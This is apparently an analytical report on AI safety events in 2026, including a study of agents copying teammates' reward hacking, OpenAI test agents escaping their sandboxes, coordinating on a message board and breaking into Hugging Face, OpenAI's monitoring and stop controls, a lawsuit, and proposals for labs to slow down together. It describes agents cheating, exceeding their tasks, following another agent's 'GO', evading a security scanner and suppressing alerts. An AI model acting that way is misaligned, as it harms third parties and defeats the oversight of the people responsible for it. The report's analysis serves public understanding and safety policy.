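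Agents probably cheat more in teams than their individual scores suggest. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six frontier models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly did so after seeing a teammate cheat. When the record showed that somebody had accepted the teammate's cheat, 94 percent copied it. Even when the cheat was marked as rejected, agents copied it in most cases. On new problems, 70 percent of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 percent of those that had seen an empty record. A company that buys a thousand agents because of a 4 percent individual score could therefore see a much higher rate of cheating when they work together.

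The tracker will make Zuckerberg's claim easier to check over the next year. If he is right, Grok and the cheaper Gemini models should either improve quickly or lose business customers to the models ranked above them. Either outcome would be good evidence that the market punishes cheating that hurts the buyer. It would punish cases like the deleted file, where the loss falls on another team, only if buyers also cared about harm to others.

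## OpenAI's slowdown after its agents broke into Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were trying to cheat on a test did damage outside it, unlike the agents that cheat in Gray Swan's tests. They broke into Hugging Face, a company that runs a platform for sharing AI models and datasets. OpenAI then paused part of its training. It later launched the most capable product it had ever sold, and in September it held back a model that it had planned to release.

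### What the agents did

OpenAI was measuring how well several of its models could hack, using ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw to retrieve a hidden code. It reduced the models' safeguards to measure their full ability, and put each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the 898 tasks included 198 that none of its models had ever solved, so some may have been impossible.

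Agents that were stuck on such tasks got around their isolation, found one another and set up a message board. OpenAI let two METR researchers and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another safety organisation, investigate what happened next. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents on the board sent more than 70,000 messages and files in under a week. About 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, using login credentials they had found online and previously unknown software flaws. Hugging Face said the intruders got into five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

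Wijk and colleagues concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the automated scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to produce the hidden codes, but they expected the scorer to check whether they had obtained them in the intended way. OpenAI's version of the scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

The agents also cooperated in ways nobody had asked for. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and others gave up the chance to pass their own task to gather information for the group. Many noted in their reasoning that the attack was unethical or outside their task, then joined anyway. One hesitated until another agent posted the word "GO", which it treated as permission. A few refused to take part.

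### Why it alarmed OpenAI

OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" because the agents had worked around technical controls and taken dangerous actions that no human directed. One of the outside investigators wrote in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* that the incident might be the last such warning we get.

OpenAI had also missed several chances to stop the agents. In late May, an internal team saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service, and the security team repaired it without realising what the agents had been doing there. OpenAI restarted the tests, and the agents rebuilt their message board within days. OpenAI's security monitoring raised an alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face publicly reported a break-in. By then the agents also had full control of one of OpenAI's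 research clusters.

OpenAI already had a tool that could have caught the agents. It uses other models to read an agent's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out as it works, and flag anything suspicious. OpenAI was not running these monitors on the tests involved in the breach. It later tried its current monitors on the records and found that they would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, explained that the company had underestimated what the model could do, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*.

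OpenAI's training had probably made the agents behave worse, so better security would not have solved the whole problem. One training run rewarded them for looking for hidden files and probing the limits of their tools, and they learned to do both more and more often.

The products customers used were much safer. ChatGPT's normal instructions and software could reduce a model's tendency to attack infrastructure during the test more than a hundredfold. This partly supports Zuckerberg's view that the market rewards safety, since OpenAI had put its strongest protections on what it sold. But it had left a more dangerous version running in its laboratory, where customers could not see it.

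The outside investigation makes the account of the agents' behaviour fairly trustworthy. The three investigators spent a total of six days at OpenAI, took no payment from it and read more than a thousand complete records of agents' work. OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report, but they wrote that it had removed nothing important to their conclusions apart from what they noted. They did not examine OpenAI's remedies, so the following account of the slowdown relies mostly on the company's own statements.

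### A partial pause

OpenAI (2026) disclosed its part in the break-in on 21 July and said it was tightening controls "at the cost of research velocity". It had also stopped running its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that might reach the internet, and then let projects resume case by case. It shut down the research model mainly responsible, which it had never planned to release. In a separate July post, OpenAI said it had also paused internal use of a new model after incidents including one in which the model deliberately got around a security scanner.

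OpenAI described the pause most fully on 18 August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). It had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a reward, which is how the agents had learned to probe their surroundings. OpenAI also put its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until it had more evidence that its models were aligned. It continued smaller training runs and announced no pause in pretraining, the earlier stage in which a model learns to predict text.

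Two weeks is far shorter than the slowdown of more than four years that would be best for the labs in Gan's scenario. Postponing the largest run was potentially a much bigger sacrifice, but OpenAI didn't say how long it had expected the run to take or what the delay would cost.

OpenAI estimated that its new monitoring adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. Detectors that use little computing power inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass anything suspicious to automated investigators that use more. The system is supposed to raise an alert within 30 minutes. For the most serious alerts, staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm, and otherwise they are expected to pause the work.

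Suppose a lab has 1,200 chips for running agents during training and tests. With monitoring, 1,000 of them run the agents and 200 run the monitor, so the lab gets about 17 percent less done. That is a substantial amount of computing power, but it is less than a fifth of OpenAI's total because it applies only to the monitored work. It is also separate from the 20 percent that OpenAI pledged to its Superalignment team in 2023. The lab recovers some of the money it spends on monitoring, because a monitor that catches cheating also stops the lab from training a model to cheat, which customers dislike.

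### The Preparedness Framework and its clause about rivals

OpenAI had a second reason to slow down in August. Its Preparedness Framework, a safety policy dating from December 2023, sorts dangerous capabilities into levels. OpenAI may not release a model at the High level until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. At the Critical level, the framework also requires safeguards during development, whether or not the company plans a release. A group of senior staff recommends safeguards, OpenAI's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's Safety and Security Committee oversees them.

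Under OpenAI's framework, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, for example, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected systems without human help. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule this out for its upcoming model Astra, which had played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. It paused any internal work on Astra that didn't meet stricter security requirements. The framework required something like this, so OpenAI followed its own rule when it was inconvenient to do so. Anthropic had dropped its comparable promise six months earlier.

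Eleven days later OpenAI said it would "evolve" the framework, a change news reports called a rewrite. It reasoned, sensibly, that the framework mostly covers what a model is able to do, while the July incident also depended on what the models were inclined to do and on how OpenAI ran its tests. By 28 September it had some early guidelines. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that labs should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. OpenAI was still working on a framework to make this a rule.

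In 2025, OpenAI added an escape clause to the framework it is now replacing. If another developer releases a High or Critical model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first confirm that this has happened and judge that the change would not meaningfully add to the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change publicly and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's.

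The clause makes most sense for misuse. If criminals can already use a rival's unprotected model to write malware, strict limits on an equally capable OpenAI model prevent little extra crime. The clause makes much less sense for loss of control, because a rival's recklessness doesn't make OpenAI's own model less dangerous, so the condition about overall risk could never be met. The clause also lets OpenAI lower its standards because a competitor is careless, although OpenAI promises to keep them somewhat above the competitor's. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tightened its requirements and did not invoke the clause. It will be worth checking whether the new framework keeps the clause, particularly if it now applies to alignment.

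### The launch of GPT-6 Astra

On 1 September, OpenAI confirmed in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra had reached the Critical level. It released the model as GPT-6 Astra two days later, 27 days after it first warned about Astra and 16 days after it wrote that a significant number of Astra projects were still on hold.

Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that a small set of organisations got the model first and that paying customers would follow within days. OpenAI kept the strongest hacking abilities for a small group of trusted testers. In its *Safety overview* (2026), OpenAI said it had significantly strengthened the protections against harmful use. It is unclear how much the pause delayed Astra, because OpenAI's August posts don't give the original planned release date.

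The most awkward fact about the launch is that OpenAI sold a model whose reasoning is harder to monitor just after making such monitoring one of its main defences against another incident like July's. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra* (Patience, 2026) reports that the model's system card shows a real decline in how easily people can monitor Astra's reasoning for misalignment. OpenAI could answer that customers use Astra behind other protections, which had proved very effective in its own tests, but OpenAI's researchers would be using Astra too.

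### Altman's statements and the shelving of GPT-6.1 Astra

Eight days after the launch, Altman told *Fortune* that OpenAI put safety above any business considerations. He said that a 10 percent risk of a catastrophic outcome was unacceptable, and that the industry could not let "egos or incentives for profit" get in the way. *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies* (Oreskovic, 2026) also quotes him as saying he didn't think labs could "push much further on capabilities" without more progress on alignment, on understanding what a model is doing, and on monitorability, which had just declined in Astra.

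Altman was talking about the next, unreleased models, so the launch didn't strictly contradict his statement. But "much further" is vague enough to permit one more release at almost any time. OpenAI later tried to make the idea more precise by proposing thresholds shared by all labs. Altman also promised little new on safety, since OpenAI's directors had already accepted a similar legal duty in 2025.

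Within three weeks, on 28 September, OpenAI said it was holding back GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. Saachi Jain, its head of safety systems, said the model "didn't quite meet the bar", as Beaumont (2026) reports in *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*. The model had become more persistent at completing tasks, and OpenAI needed to balance this against unauthorised behaviour. The *Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story, reported that the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks.

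Customers pay for persistence because they want an agent to finish a long job without giving up. But persistence was also one of the main causes of the July attack, when agents kept trying to solve tasks that had no solution. Jain's explanation therefore describes a real conflict between safety and sales, and OpenAI chose safety. This decision differed from all nine on Amodei's list in that OpenAI held back a model partly because of how the model itself behaved.

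The sacrifice was limited, though, because OpenAI went on selling GPT-6 Astra, which was less than a month old. The next day it added a section to that model's system card about Dots, its new always-on agents, which run on the model. OpenAI also announced the slowdown a day before technology executives were due to discuss safety with President Trump, when it was useful for the company to look careful.

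Outsiders know little about how the decision was made. Jain explained it publicly, but the framework leaves such choices to OpenAI's leaders, overseen by a board committee. It would help to know who first wanted to stop the release and whether anybody objected. According to the system card (OpenAI, 2026), OpenAI had updated some of its alignment tests by 22 September and published GPT-6 Astra's results on the new versions. Publishing GPT-6.1's results too would show how far it fell short of the standard and whether it did worse than the model already on sale.

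In August, OpenAI wrote that it was training its next models to stop or ask for help when a task is broken, and to ignore unauthorised instructions from other agents. It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November, and the model had the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's tests. The training may well have worked, but showing how much of the improvement came after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 would require running the same test on that model.

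### The dismissal of three safety researchers

In October OpenAI confirmed that it had fired three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026) gives both sides' accounts. OpenAI said an investigation had found that the three "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". It called this a breach of trust and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no details of what they had shared.

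The three fired researchers wrote an open letter to OpenAI's safety oversight bodies. Balesni believes the company fired them for putting safety ahead of its near-term interests. He had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI systems monitorable, and they wrote in the letter that he had carefully removed sensitive details from anything he shared. Korbak said OpenAI told him it fired him over how he had communicated with METR, which was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation. He said that "talking to METR" was his job. All three feared that the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about safety.

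Both accounts could be partly true. The researchers may have broken a rule, and OpenAI may have enforced it more strictly than it would have for a leak that did it no harm. To judge, an outsider would need to see the messages, the policy in force at the time, and how OpenAI had treated other employees who broke it. Whatever the reason, this could seriously harm outside reviews. METR's investigators thanked OpenAI staff for answering their questions, and staff will answer more cautiously if they think a candid reply could get them fired.

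The researchers also urged OpenAI to keep its promise to let outside safety monitors into the company. OpenAI did so five weeks later. *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published on 16 November, names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as the company's first embedded assessors, outside organisations that work on its premises. The protocols for the assessments cover discussions with employees and settling disputes.

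### Controls from training to release

By 23 October OpenAI was ready to discuss returning to full speed. *Securing our frontier model training environment* describes stronger containment and has a section on resuming frontier training. The largest run was still on hold in late August, so the hold may have lasted a couple of months.

In *Managing frontier AI risk* (18 November), OpenAI set out its controls for research, internal use and public release, and said its stricter requirements were slowing its releases. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026) summarises the main controls. OpenAI now trains models in environments with no internet connection. If monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet anyway, the work stops automatically. For research workloads, OpenAI can halt a model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction to stop.

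The automatic stop is a bigger improvement than the 35 seconds. The attack on Hugging Face lasted about two and a half days, so even a slow off switch would have worked if somebody had decided to use it. The delay in July came from people who saw the signs but didn't understand them or didn't pass them on. An automatic stop removes that weakness as long as the monitoring works, which it may not always do. California's attorney general noted that in early October OpenAI itself had reported agents, already in use inside the company, that could suppress alerts and disable monitoring (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

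### California's lawsuit

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI and its parent foundation on 16 November. He alleges that OpenAI misled the public about its safety practices and tested models it knew to be dangerous without proper safeguards. *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (Huo, 2026) reports that he called the Hugging Face attack "entirely foreseeable". The warnings that OpenAI disclosed it had missed in May and July are good evidence for that claim.

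California's complaint says OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing, but had publicly disclosed only 27. Bonta also alleges that the company obstructed his inquiry, answering subpoenas with "a smattering of publicly available information", some blog posts and a few dozen redacted messages (Smalley, 2026, *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents*). OpenAI replied that it had made an "extensive and transparent effort" since July, and that the suit singled it out for a problem that every major lab has found. The gap between 80 and 27 may partly reflect different definitions of an incident.

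The fines could be small. California wants $2,500 per violation from each of the two defendants, which would total $400,000 if a court counted 80 incidents once each. A different way of counting could make the total far larger. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the practices he objects to. A judge could also order the company to change how it develops models, which would affect it much more than a fine.

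### Why OpenAI slowed down

The first weeks of OpenAI's pause are weak evidence of its priorities, because almost any company would have stopped some work in July. OpenAI's agents had taken over part of its own research network, and another attack on an outsider could have been ruinous. The long hold on its largest training run and the shelving of GPT-6.1 are better evidence, because the emergency was over by then.

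Those two decisions are the best evidence that OpenAI's priorities really changed. The company also accepted a lasting cost for monitoring and gave outsiders access. The evidence against such a change is the quick launch of Astra, which was harder to monitor, along with the undisclosed incidents and the dismissals. OpenAI seems to have given safety considerably more weight after July, but not to have always put it first, despite Altman's statement that it did.

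A shortage of computing power might instead explain the slowdown, because a lab that pauses training can use the chips to serve customers. OpenAI was short of chips in September. Siddiqui (2026) reports in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 Pro plan so that existing ones could keep using Astra. But OpenAI paused training before the Astra launch, and it stopped accepting subscribers after the launch had increased demand. A company that was mainly trying to save chips also probably wouldn't have added a fifth to the cost of running its agents.

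Legal risk explains more. California announced its investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th, two days after OpenAI held back GPT-6.1. The pause came earlier, but OpenAI's lawyers could see the risk without a subpoena. California's SB 53 already required large developers to follow the safety frameworks they publish, and in May OpenAI had adopted a separate framework to meet that law and European rules. In June the Trump administration had also asked OpenAI to stagger the release of GPT-5.6 and get approval customer by customer, according to *The US government asks OpenAI to slow its next model’s release* (Stan, 2026). Legal risk explains the new controls well, but it explains OpenAI's published confessions less well, since Bonta quoted several of them against the company.

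The Associated Press noted in September that OpenAI also needed to raise money before selling shares to the public. Investors would want assurance that the July break-in could not happen again, which gave OpenAI a reason to tighten security and to appear cautious. But they would also want growth, and a lab loses growth when it postpones its largest training run and a new model. The planned listing therefore explains how OpenAI presented the slowdown better than it explains those postponements, which were the most expensive parts.

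More than one of these motives was probably at work, perhaps on different decisions. Internal records could separate them:

| Explanation | Evidence for it | Evidence against it |
|---|---|---|
| Change of priority | Leaders kept work on hold after it had met the security rules, because evidence of alignment was missing | Products with a launch date got exceptions |
| Shortage of computing power | Chips from paused training went to customers, and training resumed when new chips arrived | The chips stood idle or went to safety work |
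| Legal exposure | Lawyers proposed the main restrictions, and OpenAI drops them if the case ends | OpenAI accepts costly limits that no law or court requires |
| Share listing | Announcements followed the timetable of talks with investors | The limits survive a listing and a bad quarter |

Some of this could become public. The lawsuit may force OpenAI to hand over documents about what its managers knew and when. If the slowdown materially affected the business, OpenAI will have to describe it in any prospectus it files, and would face legal penalties for misleading investors. The embedded assessors could check whether training stopped and what happened to the chips, if OpenAI includes those questions in their work.

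*OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) notes that OpenAI has released its perplexity scores over time, which measure how well its models predict text. These scores track pretraining, but the pause OpenAI described in August was in reinforcement learning. The scores could therefore keep improving at the usual rate even during a genuine pause. A similar record for reinforcement learning would be a better way to check whether OpenAI had paused.

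## The proposal that all labs slow down together

OpenAI's pauses in the summer of 2026 were its own decisions and did not bind other labs. Leaders at both OpenAI and Anthropic argue that a single lab can't keep pausing because rivals will overtake it, so a slowdown has to include every frontier lab. Employees of both companies made the same argument to the US government before either company had a detailed plan.

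### A petition from inside the labs

On 28 July, employees of frontier AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the signatories asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown, in case one ever became necessary. Axios describes the proposal as an international framework that could throttle AI development. The signatories left open when to slow down, so someone could sign without wanting labs to do so that summer.

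They turned to the US government because competition discourages each company from slowing down alone. Even a lab whose staff all agreed on slowing down would have had good reason to seek the government's help, since no company can change competition law or negotiate with China.

On its first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) reports that Amodei signed, and that others came from Google, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines. Willison (2026) gives a later count of 1,324 and names Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence, among the signatories. These people see the strongest models before anyone else does. But nobody knows how many employees read the statement and declined to sign, so the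 count doesn't show how common the view is inside the labs.

Altman told reporters the next day that he had talked to White House officials about the "need" to slow down, and that OpenAI had helped shape the petition's wording. That makes the petition stronger evidence that at least one company wanted the government to act, but less convincing as a sign of a revolt by worried staff.

Critics again suspected regulatory capture or hype. O'Callahan (2026), a signatory, replied in *Thoughts on 'Pacing The Frontier'* that he had signed because he agreed with the statement, and that everyone he knew who signed was sincere. He suspects that some people prefer to look for hidden motives because it would be disturbing if the signatories meant it. He is probably right about the people he knows, but their employers may have other reasons to welcome the petition. *We Should Slow Down* (2026), whose author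 missed the petition while on holiday, also supports pacing, and says that market competition and the need to pay off debts are driving the two leading companies.

Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, endorsed the petition a week after it appeared and called for "clear, mandatory rules of the road" (Office of Congressman Josh Gottheimer, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*, 2026). The debate about when to slow down became more urgent in August. Mowshowitz writes in *The Pacing of the Frontier* that many people grew far more alarmed after learning that OpenAI's models had shared a message board for months before anyone at the company understood what it was.

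### Coxon's case for acting alone

Jacob Coxon, the Anthropic engineer who resigned in September and called for a pause, argued that labs should act without waiting for one another. Evan Hubinger, Anthropic's head of alignment, replied to him publicly about the risk of extinction. Mills reports in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (2026) that Hubinger also wrote on X that month that development was "quickly becoming too fast for us to keep safe". He shared much of the worry about speed but stayed at the company.

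Coxon distinguishes the claim that a lab which slowed down alone would lose too much from the claim that its sacrifice would achieve nothing. People often treat the two as one. The petition's signatories have a good case for the first claim, but the second is much harder to defend. Even if there were five equally dangerous labs, one that stopped alone would remove a fifth of the danger, unless its staff and customers moved to the other four and sped them up.

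If a lab stops, its rivals might also slow down a little, as Gan's model predicts. But the lab would give up most of its influence, which Anthropic's leaders believe makes other labs safer. Coxon's proposal is therefore more appealing to someone who doubts the race to the top than to someone who thinks Anthropic's presence prevents more harm than it causes.

### Why Amodei changed his mind

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei gave two reasons for wanting to slow down. One was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since roughly that summer, mainly because AI was helping to build its successors. He thought AI could advance faster than people's ability to understand and control it.

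His other reason was the attack on Hugging Face. It did little economic damage and hurt nobody, but he feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of agents that was just as badly aligned could take over the whole internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. He thought it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, because similar but milder incidents had happened elsewhere, including at Anthropic.

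Amodei saw little point in the 2023 proposal to pause, which Musk and many others signed. He asked then what researchers would do with the extra time. The models of 2023 could barely act as agents and weren't capable of serious deception or hacking. He writes that studying their alignment would have been like trying to learn human psychology from experiments on bacteria. Current models do cheat and deceive, so researchers can study how this behaviour arises and test ways to prevent it. He thinks an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger, if labs used the time for alignment.

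The history of alignment research partly supports Amodei. Before GPT-3 appeared in 2020, researchers had no general-purpose model to experiment on, and much of their theoretical work from that time has had little bearing on today's systems. But a pause in 2023 could have given governments time to settle how to inspect a lab, how to measure the pace of progress and what competition law allows. Officials and companies were still working on all three in late 2026, when, by Amodei's own account, AI was moving much faster.

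Amodei proposed three steps, which he said need not happen strictly in order. What he asked of others went much further than what Anthropic promised to do by itself:

| Step | What Amodei wants | What Anthropic promised in September |
|---|---|---|
| Embedded evaluators | Every frontier lab gives a team of outsiders ongoing access like an employee's, and governments make this compulsory | To do this now, whatever its rivals do |
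| Coordination among democracies | Labs agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with governments' help | No limit of its own |
| Global coordination | Democracies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as anyone can verify them | Nothing it could do alone |

The embedded evaluators are supposed to check that a lab follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any later promise to slow down. He compares it with banking, where supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. However, bank supervisors answer to a regulator that can punish the bank, while evaluators work inside Anthropic because the company agreed to have them. Anthropic's commitment to let them in did not require it to slow down.

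Amodei's estimate of 6 to 12 months, counted from September 2026, means the swarm he fears could exist sometime between March and September 2027. Legislatures seldom pass a major law that quickly, and international agreements usually take longer. If he is right, the steps in his plan that would actually slow AI may come too late, which is a good argument for Coxon's view that labs should start without them.

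### Five principles for a law

In November, Amodei returned to the subject and outlined a federal law with five elements: compulsory risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and general pacing of frontier AI development.

He wanted the federal rules to be a minimum that states could exceed in most areas, unlike those in the draft bill Anthropic had circulated in October. He also wanted AI companies to stay liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even if they complied with the new law. Mowshowitz strongly agrees with both positions, but he thinks courts aren't enough, because liability alone doesn't give companies the right incentives.

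The speed limit would be the hardest of the five to enforce. Suppose the law forbade a lab from using AI to more than double the speed its research had before AI contributed much. METR's estimate for Anthropic in the autumn was too imprecise to show whether the company was over that limit, even though METR had deep access to its data and staff. A limit on, for example, the computing power that AI agents use for research would be easier to check, but also easier to get around, since labs could use more efficient agents.

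Mowshowitz has a more basic doubt about whether extra time would be enough. He thinks Amodei has to believe that operational excellence and moderate caution can reduce the danger to an acceptable level, because nothing else would justify Anthropic's strategy. Mowshowitz grants that safeguards solve most problems with today's systems in practice. But if aligning much smarter models needs a scientific breakthrough and not just careful engineering, an extra year or two might only postpone the disaster.

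Anthropic said in November that it had begun working with embedded evaluators, and Amodei described this and other actions as first steps towards following the five principles voluntarily. He hoped to formalise them over time. Anthropic also told Mills that it had delayed pretraining of a recent model to allow for more security. The delay is a more direct sacrifice than admitting evaluators, because pretraining is the stage at which labs race each other.

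### OpenAI's shared thresholds

OpenAI's leaders moved towards a similar position in the autumn. Kanchwala, in *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, reports that in September Altman answered the calls for pacing by supporting independent auditors and shared standards, but said that pacing did not mean an end to innovation. Outlook Business' *OpenAI scientist warns AI could outpace human control, calls for slowdowns* reports that Pachocki said the same month that labs could not deal with the risks alone and needed to work with governments. In November, Pachocki proposed industry-wide limits and published a record of OpenAI's progress to help define them. Altman called this the most important thing OpenAI had published in a while.

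Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*. They argued that society should limit how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, though they thought it imperative to keep building smarter AI. They wrote that OpenAI would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and that every frontier lab should be willing to make the same commitment.

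Their plan has two principles, as Constantin explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). The limits may loosen as safety methods improve and people's abilities grow, and a lab must show it has sufficient safeguards before going past each threshold. The first test would be whether people can still monitor what a model is doing.

OpenAI suggests using perplexity, alongside other tests, to decide when a model has reached a threshold. Perplexity, which OpenAI calls its "closest approximation of model IQ", measures how well a model predicts text, and a lower score is better. If a model gives the first word of a two-word text a probability of 1/2 and the second a probability of 1/8, the product is 1/16, and its square root, 1/4, is the typical probability per word. The perplexity is the inverse of that, 4, which means the model is as uncertain as if it had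 been choosing among four equally likely words each time.

Labs could agree, for instance, that no lab will train a model with a perplexity below 4 on a certain text until its monitors catch 99 percent of deliberately planted misbehaviour. They would all have to use the same text and keep it out of their training data, since a model that has memorised a text predicts it almost perfectly. They would also need to predict the score before training, or a lab would only learn afterwards that it had crossed the line. This is feasible because perplexity usually falls fairly predictably as labs add computing power and data.

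Perplexity has other weaknesses as a limit. A lab could use reinforcement learning to make a model much better at hacking without changing its perplexity much. Perplexity is also a poor measure of how a model compares with people, because language models already predict text better than people do. The limit would therefore depend heavily on OpenAI's other tests. The first of these is awkward for OpenAI, because a strict rule on monitoring might have stopped the launch of GPT-6 Astra.

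Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check that labs obeyed it, or what would happen to a lab that broke it. Downes (2026) concludes in *People must remain in control of the future* that their plan is "a fancy (though thankfully brief) way of saying there are no limits". That's fair as the plan stands, since a limit without a number can't stop anyone. But somebody has to propose the form of an agreement before labs can bargain over the numbers, and OpenAI has at least published some of its own scores, which others could use.

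### Whether labs may agree

Even if every lab wanted to slow down, antitrust law might prevent them from agreeing to do so. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) makes this argument about the coordinated, verified pause that Anthropic had raised as a possibility. American law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and courts are especially suspicious of agreements to produce less, which cartels use to keep prices up. Labs that improved their models more slowly could also spend less on chips and charge more for the models they already had.

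Good intentions may not protect the labs from antitrust law. In 1978 the US Supreme Court ruled against a society of engineers that had banned competitive bidding among its members. The engineers argued that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings, but the court refused to accept that competition itself could be the danger. An agreement to slow AI would be open to a similar legal challenge, because its purpose is to reduce competition.

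The usual reply to the antitrust objection is that the government can impose the limit itself. Companies may lobby together for a law, and obeying it would not be a conspiracy. Congress could also exempt safety agreements from antitrust rules. Amodei acknowledges that some useful kinds of coordination are legally difficult and will need government support. The objection therefore makes the proposal depend on politicians but doesn't defeat it. It also gives no lab an excuse for failing to slow down on its own, since antitrust law doesn't stop a company from making that decision independently.

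### China and the length of the lead

Opponents of a slowdown often say that it would let China win. Amodei shares the concern, and he wants to combine safety talks with China with continued export controls on advanced chips. Mowshowitz lists three chip bills that he supports, and he thinks America's advantage is large enough to allow reasonable precautions.

Amodei hopes that slowing down will gain a year or two, but a Chinese model took only about eight months to nearly match Mythos at hacking. If Chinese labs kept improving at that speed while American labs stood still, they would catch up in hacking well before a one-year delay ended. American labs would still make some progress, though, and Chinese labs would probably slow down somewhat too. Part of their progress may come from distillation, which means training a model on a stronger model's answers, so slower American progress would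 give them less to copy. Amodei has also called for a crackdown on distillation.

Slowing down together with China would avoid the problem, but China's leaders may suspect that a country that restricts their chips wants an agreement mainly to preserve its lead. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* is fairly pessimistic about regulation, though more hopeful about it within countries than between them. But it warns against ruling out an extraordinary effort, because political will could change dramatically once AI starts to transform the world. In November, Amodei praised the White House for steps towards a hotline on which the United States and China would report AI incidents to each other. The hotline wouldn't slow AI development, but the two governments would need a channel like it for anything more ambitious.

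### The price of delay

The benefits that a slowdown would delay are more personal to Amodei than to many of his critics. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and he himself has survived an early-stage cancer that would not have been treatable fifty years ago. He expects AI to help cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years, but he argues that progress will still seem fast if labs slow down.

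A rough calculation shows that the dispute depends on how large a disaster people fear and how much a delay would reduce its probability. Suppose a year's delay holds back cures that would have saved 5 million lives. With about 8 billion people alive, the delay saves more lives than are lost, on average, if it lowers the chance of human extinction by more than about 0.06 percentage points. If the disaster would kill 80 million people, the delay has to lower its probability by more than 6.25 points. People who fear extinction will therefore accept a delay for a much smaller reduction in risk than people who expect smaller disasters. Neither group should accept a delay if labs do nothing useful with the time.

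Governments can also make up some of the time lost to a slowdown by approving drugs faster. A new drug spends years in trials and reviews after its discovery, and Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports that Amodei wants agencies such as the Food and Drug Administration to speed up the approval of drugs discovered by AI. If they did, patients might get some cures as early as they would have without a slowdown.

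### Checking, and who gains

A lab that slows down needs to know that its rivals have slowed down too. As Fudenberg and Koh showed, this is harder when firms can hide what they have built. Evaluators who work inside every lab could see training runs that outsiders can't. But they would help the other labs only if they could report what they saw, and METR had to leave most of its best evidence about Anthropic out of its public report. Evaluators could solve this by publishing only whether a lab had stayed within the limit. The other labs would then have to trust the evaluators' judgement without seeing the data, much as countries rely on nuclear inspectors.

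Smaller competitors have another reason to object, since a slowdown might protect the companies already in front. Amodei writes that a coordinated strategy would give frontier labs time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". Keeping that advantage makes it easier for the leaders to agree.

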